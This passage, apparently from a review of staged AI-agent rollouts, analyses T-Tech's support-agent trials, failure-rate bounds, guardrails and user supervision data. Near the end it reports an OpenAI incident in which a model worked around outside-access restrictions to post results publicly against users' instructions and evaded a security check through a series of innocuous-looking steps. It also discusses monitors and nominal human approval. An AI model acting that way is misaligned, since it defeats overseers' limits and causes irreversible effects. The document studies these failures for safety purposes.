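Borovkov and colleagues do not publish the results a slice must achieve before it leaves calibration. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) does give an explicit rule, for releasing new versions of a production chat agent. The team releases a version only if it passes every check in three layers of tests. If some checks fail but at least 60% pass in each layer, a person decides whether to release it. If fewer than 60% pass in any layer, the team blocks the release. A written rule makes it harder to excuse a bad result, but the team cannot use it to estimate how often the agent will fail in production.

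A count of reviewed cases can at least put a limit on that rate. Suppose the agent fails in a share $p$ of cases, independently of one another. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

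Winkler, Smith and Fryback call this the Rule of Three in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* and describe it as very accurate for large $n$. After 300 clean cases, engineers can rule out only failure rates above 1%. In a slice with 10,000 cases a month, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 100 failures a month. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* uses the same rule to warn surgeons against calling a technique safe just because no patient has yet been harmed.

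If some cases do fail, the team needs more of them to support the same claim.

| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to rule out rates above 1% | Cases needed to rule out rates above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 | 7,800 |

The formula also requires reviewers to notice every failure. If they notice only half, finding none in 300 cases rules out only failure rates above 2%. Cases that share a cause provide less evidence too. For example, 300 requests from one quiet week may include none handled during an outage.

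Drift weakens the claim further, because the bound describes the conditions under which the team collected the cases. Suppose 300 clean cases arrive evenly over four weeks, and the bank changes a procedure at the start of the fourth. Only 75 of them test the agent under the new procedure, so the bound for current conditions is 4%, not 1%. Changing the agent has the same effect. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends treating any version that changes during a canary as a new candidate, unless the team has a separately justified method for continuous learning. A slice with 30 cases a week would need ten weeks to reach 300, and the agent or the bank's procedures may change in that time.

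Checking the results repeatedly can also let an agent pass by luck. An agent that fails in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. But if the team restarts the count after each failure and promotes the agent at its first clean run of 300, the agent will eventually pass without improving, after about 1,900 cases on average. Trying many versions has a similar effect. If ten versions all fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through 300 cases without a failure is about 40%.

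A team can avoid this by fixing the number of cases in advance and counting every failure among them. If it plans to check the results ten times, or to try ten versions, it can divide the 5% allowance by ten. Each clean run must then contain about 530 cases instead of 300, because $-\ln 0.005 \approx 5.3$. Running the extra cases is a modest burden compared with the harm of promoting an agent that passed by luck.

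### Guardrails and the return to copilot mode

No practical number of clean cases can guarantee future performance, so T-Tech keeps the option of reversing a promotion. Each slice of traffic has its own guardrails, which are limits on measures that the team monitors continuously. The measures include the estimated precision of critical actions, rejected closings, corrective work by operators, customer satisfaction and "returns", which probably means customers who come back with the same problem.

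Monitoring by slice matters because an average can hide a local failure. If the share of acceptable actions falls from 90% to 50% in a slice with 5% of the traffic, the overall figure drops by only two points. When a guardrail triggers, T-Tech's system responds in that slice alone:

1. It switches off selective automation and returns the slice to copilot mode.
2. Operators handle critical actions again, and their decisions supply fresh training data.
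3. Engineers retrain both the policy and the critic on recent cases.
4. They set a new threshold, because a score of 0.90 from the new critic may not mean what it meant before.
5. The slice goes through calibration again before full automation resumes.

Retraining on recent cases removes outdated procedures from the data, but also old examples of rare requests. T-Tech normally replaces a dataset after one business cycle or series of experiments, so a request that comes up once a year may be missing from most datasets. This is another reason to keep small slices in copilot mode.

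Some of the measures are slow to show problems. A customer with the wrong phone number may not complain for days, and few people answer satisfaction surveys. Engineers can see changes in the agent's behaviour sooner, and without human labels. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends watching how often an agent uses each tool and repeating the stress tests when the pattern shifts. If the agent suddenly closes twice as many chats as last week, engineers can investigate before complaints arrive. T-Tech already runs a daily check of this kind on its inputs. The check calculates the share of sessions that fail validation rules, for example because of an unknown button, and alerts engineers when the share exceeds a limit.

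Sensitive guardrails produce false alarms. With 40 slices and five measures, a team that checks each measure once a day makes 200 checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about two slices a day will return to copilot mode when nothing is wrong. Looser limits would reduce these interruptions but let real problems continue for longer. A false alarm takes up operators' time, while a missed failure can harm customers, so slices with severe or irreversible actions justify tighter limits.

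Falling back also depends on having enough operators. If an outage or redesign trips the guardrails in every automated slice at once, the 45% of sessions that ran without an operator would need one again. The number of sessions needing an operator would rise by about four-fifths, probably on a day when more customers than usual are asking for help.

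## What production evidence shows

Companies and researchers have studied agents in live use in four main ways. The table ranks these by how well they separate an agent's effect from other factors.

| Design | How it works | Main weakness | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized test | Chance decides who gets the agent | Covers only the versions and weeks in the test | T-Tech, Nubank, Alibaba |
| Comparison without randomization | Researchers compare results before and after adoption, or between groups that formed by themselves | The groups may differ in other ways | Open-source projects, a financial platform |
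| Usage data | A company counts what its users do | Shows behaviour but rarely its results | Anthropic |
| Company account | A company describes what happened | The company chooses what to report | OpenAI |

### T-Tech's randomized tests

In three tests, T-Tech randomly assigned how the bank would handle each customer's requests. The main measure was operator active time, the average time operators spent working per customer. Cases the agent handled alone counted as zero.

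| Comparison | Customers per group | Days | Active time (seconds) | Reported change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators only → selective automation | 15,500 | 7 | 227.37 → 139.15 | −39% | −42% to −35% |
| Scripted chatbot with operators → selective automation | 77,000 | 32 | 124.67 → 104.72 | −16% | −20% to −12% |
| Operator confirms every closing → no required confirmation | 17,000 | 7 | 187.66 → 150.13 | −25% | −28% to −23% |

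The last row contains an error. A fall from 187.66 to 150.13 seconds is 20%, which lies outside the reported interval. Borovkov and colleagues probably got 25% by dividing the saving of 37.53 seconds by the lower figure instead of the higher one. If they calculated the interval the same way, the correct interval runs from about −22% to −19%. The other two percentages match their averages.

The design is otherwise sound. Both groups in each test faced the same season and marketing campaigns, and T-Tech checked beforehand that they had similar traffic, escalation rates and active time. But the same operators served both groups. If automation freed some of their time, they may have spent longer on customers in the comparison group, which would exaggerate the saving.

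The saving also depends heavily on what the agent replaces. Selective automation saved about 24.5 hours of work per 1,000 customers compared with operators alone, but about 5.5 hours compared with the scripted chatbot, which already handled common requests. A company that already has a working chatbot should expect a saving closer to the smaller figure.

The share of sessions that ran without an operator, 45%, is a less reliable measure than active time. T-Tech counts a session as automated if the agent is waiting for a reply and the customer does not write back before a time limit. A customer who gives up in frustration therefore counts as a success, and if she returns later, her message opens a new session. Active time is harder to distort because it includes all the work on each customer, although it misses any work on customers who return after the test ends.

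Active time also fell by a smaller percentage than the share of sessions that were automated. If each customer had one session and the 45% applies to the operators-only test, each automated case saved about 196 seconds (88.22 ÷ 0.45), less than the earlier average of 227 seconds per case. Either the agent mostly took over shorter cases, or operators needed longer than before for the cases it handed to them.

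The confirmation test comes closest to measuring a stage of the rollout because it compares operation with and without the closing review used in the calibration period. The review and any repairs take operators about 10.4 hours per 1,000 customers. Whether that time is well spent depends on how many mistakes the review catches, which Borovkov and colleagues do not report. If it catches a serious mistake in 1% of cases, preventing each one takes about an hour. At 0.1%, it takes more than ten hours, which may still be reasonable for a wrongly replaced phone number but not for a clumsy message.

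The paper doesn't report customer satisfaction or return visits for these tests, although T-Tech monitors both as guardrails. It also doesn't report how long customers waited when the agent handed a case to an operator.

### Quality scores and rare errors

Borovkov and colleagues claim that automation saved this time "without degrading support quality level", because quality scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount in any of the tests. They publish neither the average scores nor an interval for the difference, so readers have to estimate how large a decline the tests could have missed.

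T-Tech's quality department scored random chats from 0 to 100 on the form it uses to assess employees. Twelve trained evaluators scored 400 chats a day, with three scoring each chat, and their scores agreed well. The paper calls the scoring blind, but it is unclear whether this means that evaluators did not know which workflow had handled a chat or only that they could not see each other's scores.

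If σ is the standard deviation of the scores and each group has $n$ scored chats, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups is

$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

T-Tech assumed a σ of 30 when it planned the sample. According to the paper, evaluators scored 400 chats "per slice" each day, which could mean 400 for each group in a test or 400 for both groups together. The table covers both readings. Its last column gives the true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time.

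| Scored chats | Per group | Margin of error (points) | Detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, 400 per group | 400 | ±4.2 | 5.9 |
| One week, 400 a day shared by both groups | 1,400 | ±2.2 | 3.2 |
| One week, 400 a day per group | 2,800 | ±1.6 | 2.2 |
| 32 days, 400 a day per group | 12,800 | ±0.7 | 1.1 |

A one-week test could therefore easily miss a decline of one or two points. A two-point decline could mean that one extra chat in 50 drops from a perfect score to zero. Among the 15,500 customers in the automated group of the operators-only test, that would be about 310 people.

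To show that quality stayed the same, T-Tech would need an equivalence test. The team would first choose the largest decline it would accept, say two points, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the change in quality lies above −2. Suppose a week of scoring finds a decline of one point with a margin of error of 1.6. The interval runs from −2.6 to +0.6, so the decline is not statistically significant, but it could still be larger than two points.

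Even a precise average would be a poor measure of serious mistakes, because the form mixes them with trivial ones. It deducts points for grammatical errors and missing greetings as well as for misinformation with critical consequences and actions the customer did not request. An agent that always greets customers and writes correctly might gain a point on average, but ruining one chat in 100 would cancel that gain.

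An increase in rare errors is hard to detect even if evaluators count those errors separately. Suppose the share of cases with a serious error rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. With 2,800 scored chats per group, evaluators would see about three such cases in one group and eight in the other, a difference that usually wouldn't be statistically significant. The average score would fall by at most 0.2 points. But across 100,000 cases, 200 more customers would experience a serious error.

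The tests give good evidence that T-Tech's agent saves operators' time and that average quality did not fall sharply, but little evidence about whether serious mistakes became more common.

### The untested effect of staging

None of T-Tech's tests compares a staged rollout with an immediate one. Every customer in an automated group dealt with an agent that had already gone through the earlier stages. The savings show what the finished system can do, but a system that skipped copilot mode might have saved as much.

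Staged deployment is meant to produce better training data and let fewer mistakes reach customers, but the evidence that it does so is uneven. Benchmark gains from DAgger-style training suggest that corrections improve an agent, though only in simulated or isolated work. While operators are blocking bad actions, fewer mistakes reach customers almost by definition. How much harm staging prevents over a whole rollout is unknown.

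A direct test would randomly assign whole slices of traffic to different rollouts, because all cases in a slice share a policy and a critic. The first group of slices would go through copilot mode and calibration. The second would start selective automation as soon as engineers had trained a policy on logs, with the policy's own confidence as the score. The third would also skip copilot mode, but would use a critic trained on staff judgments of the agent's proposals for recorded cases. Comparing the second and third groups would show what a trained critic adds, and comparing the first and third would show what operators' live involvement adds. The bank would count serious errors in every group from the first day of the rollout.

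Such a test would be hard to run. With 40 slices, each group would have only 13 or 14, and slices differ so much in difficulty that only a large effect would be detectable. The bank would also have to expose some customers to an agent it had reason to distrust, so it could include only slices where mistakes are mild and reversible.

Other randomized tests leave the same gap. Alcobaça and colleagues' live tests at Nubank compared versions of an agent rather than ways of introducing one. Alibaba tested two levels of autonomy, but months apart. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week test in early 2024 that covered 5,940 support workers with less than a year's experience, some of whom had an AI assistant. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a test of 647 workers in August 2024. The treated group supervised an agent on suitable chats and handled the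 rest themselves, while the comparison group handled every chat.

Alibaba randomized by worker rather than by customer, which lets researchers see whether supervising an agent affects the quality of a worker's other chats. The day after each test ended, Alibaba began giving the system to all workers. By August, few if any workers could have started with the agent without first having access to the assistant, so the two experiments do not show whether the order mattered.

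Rules for promoting an agent have even less support. One such rule is to automate a type of action once people approve about 95% of the agent's proposals unchanged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of evidence on running such agents, traces this rule to a single article by a practitioner, which gives no measurements of its effects. Under this rule, T-Tech could not have automated any of the four critical commands for which it reports acceptance rates, because the highest rate, for transfers, was 91.7%. T-Tech's gate instead selects which individual actions to automate within each type. Nobody has tested which approach causes fewer errors.

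### Comparisons without randomization

The closest thing to a comparison of rollout orders is *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), a study of open-source projects that adopted coding agents at different times. It compares how each project changed after adoption with how projects that had not adopted an agent changed. Some projects started with an agent. Others had already used AI-assisted editors, in which a programmer controls each code change, so their path resembles a copilot stage followed by an autonomous one.

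Development sped up considerably only in projects whose first AI tool was an agent. Those that had used an AI-assisted editor first gained little or only briefly. They had probably already sped up when they adopted the editor, so this does not mean that the gradual path was worse. A fair comparison would measure the total gain since before each project used any AI tool.

The quality results are more relevant to staging. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by roughly 18% and code complexity by 35%. These problems persisted whether or not a project had already used an AI-assisted editor, so earlier experience with a more limited tool evidently did not prevent them. But the projects chose their own tools and had no formal stages, critics or promotion rules, so the finding is weak evidence about a bank that uses operators' corrections to retrain its agent.

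*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 GitHub developers across three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. It matches adopters with similar developers and compares the two groups over time. This design can estimate what each generation of tools adds, but the effect of adopting them in a particular order is difficult to separate from developers' reasons for choosing that order. For example, a developer may move from autocomplete to an autonomous agent because autocomplete worked well for them.

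Customer support offers a comparison between two systems in use at the same time. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial platform's support agent. The agent's limits stay fixed instead of loosening as it improves. A language model interprets the customer's question, then selects an answer from the platform's help articles, asks for clarification or proposes a handoff. Ordinary program code controls which customer records the system consults, how many times the model may ask for clarification and whether a handoff takes place, so the model cannot gain authority by being confident.

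After launch, reviewers judged 1,508 sessions with this agent and 1,508 with the older system, which retrieved help articles and wrote an answer from them. They rated 89.52% of the agent's sessions correct, compared with 79.00% for the older system. The 95% interval for the difference is about 8 to 13 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The sessions came from different entry points on the platform, however, and customers at one entry point may ask easier questions. Suppose both systems answered 95% of simple questions and 65% of difficult ones correctly. The mix of questions would then explain the whole gap if simple questions made up about 82% of the agent's sessions and 47% of the older system's. That would be a large difference, so the agent is probably better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Wu and colleagues call the comparison descriptive rather than causal.

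Wu and colleagues also tested several versions on the same 200 sessions, held out of training. The original version handled 86.5% correctly. Better ranking of the help articles raised this to 88.5%, preference training alone raised it to 90.5%, and the two together raised it to 92.5%. They do not claim that these gains, of four, eight and twelve sessions, are statistically significant.

The preference training used DPO, the method that made T-Tech's policy worse. The team here used only 117 pairs, selected for high confidence and drawn from three kinds of mistake: answering when the agent should have asked, asking when it should have answered, and choosing the wrong article. T-Tech's pairs came directly from operators' overrides and repeated the same few contrasts. The difference suggests that careful selection of pairs matters, although eight sessions are weak evidence.

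The team has not tested the fixed limits separately. It has yet to label enough data to measure how well the system decides when to consult its rules, ask for clarification or hand over. The results support the workflow as a whole, but they don't show how much of its accuracy comes from keeping authority in code.

### How users widen an agent's permissions

Users of coding agents often decide for themselves how much supervision to give up. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how that changes with experience in Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions increased as well, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the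 point where the agent stops.)

The longest turns also got longer. The top 0.1% lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth and did not jump when new models appeared, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust explains part of it.

This pattern looks like informal staging, in which people first approve each action and later watch for trouble. But the figures compare users with different amounts of experience, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually trusting from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they disliked. The data do not show whether mistakes became more or less common as supervision loosened.

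Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines which decisions people keep, using about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it. An expert's message typically led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice's. A Claude model classified the decisions and rated the users' expertise, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

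People may also review plans more carefully than single actions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Harmless requests explain part of the gap, but an approval stage might still work better if the agent asked once about its overall approach instead of asking about each step. T-Tech's policy predicts one action at a time, so it doesn't give operators a plan to review.

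The same report suggests that much of the official supervision is nominal. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent has more autonomy than its configuration indicates when people approve its actions as a formality. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and planting incorrect proposals that the software blocks before they take effect. T-Tech publishes acceptance rates but no test with planted errors, so its copilot mode may have offered less protection than its design implies.

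Anthropic compared human approval with an automatic check. In an experiment, paid testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted, while the automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

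The experiment is the stronger evidence because both were tested on the same commands, though it does not show how often the check blocks harmless ones. The comparison of real sessions is weaker because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged automatic sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the overall rate of serious harm would be the same in both.

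*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers about granting agents more autonomy. Reliable work was mentioned in 66% of answers, and 59% asked for at least one of limits on what the agent may do, a clear view of its actions, or a way to undo them. These are stated wishes, and the usage data show that many people give up supervision without having them all.

### Pauses and reversals

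OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a rollout the company paused and partly restored. The model could work on a problem alone for very long periods, and OpenAI first gave it to a limited number of staff under monitoring. It then behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

In one case, users had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then made the public submission. In another case, it got around a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable.

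OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs and added a monitor that checks the whole run, not just the latest action. When the monitor detects a possible attempt to bypass a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a few situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and reviewers rated the missed ones as low severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

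The limited release let OpenAI find the failures before more people had access to the model, but it did not prevent one of the model's actions from having irreversible effects. Although OpenAI quickly withdrew the public submission, other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

The account is weaker as evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI gives no number of sessions, failures or false alarms. It replayed situations in which the model had already misbehaved, and it had built its new tests from such incidents, so the safeguards may work less well against new kinds of failure. The account does show a weakness that T-Tech's critic could share. The critic also scores one action at a time, so it could approve each step of a harmful sequence.

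OpenAI had to restrict its own work again in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company restored a more limited way for models to run code and reviewed individual workloads before letting them resume. A significant number were still on hold at the time of the report. The restrictions affected training and internal work rather than a service for customers, but they followed a similar pattern of stopping broadly, then restoring access piece by piece.

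Detailed accounts of failed rollouts to customers are harder to find. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a field note about an agent "factory" that was meant to run without people and failed in 2025, but does not count the note as independent evidence. Borovkov and colleagues explain how a slice returns to copilot mode, but do not report how often this has happened or how many mistakes had reached customers by then. Companies have little reason to publish such figures, so the published record probably makes staged deployment look more successful than it is.
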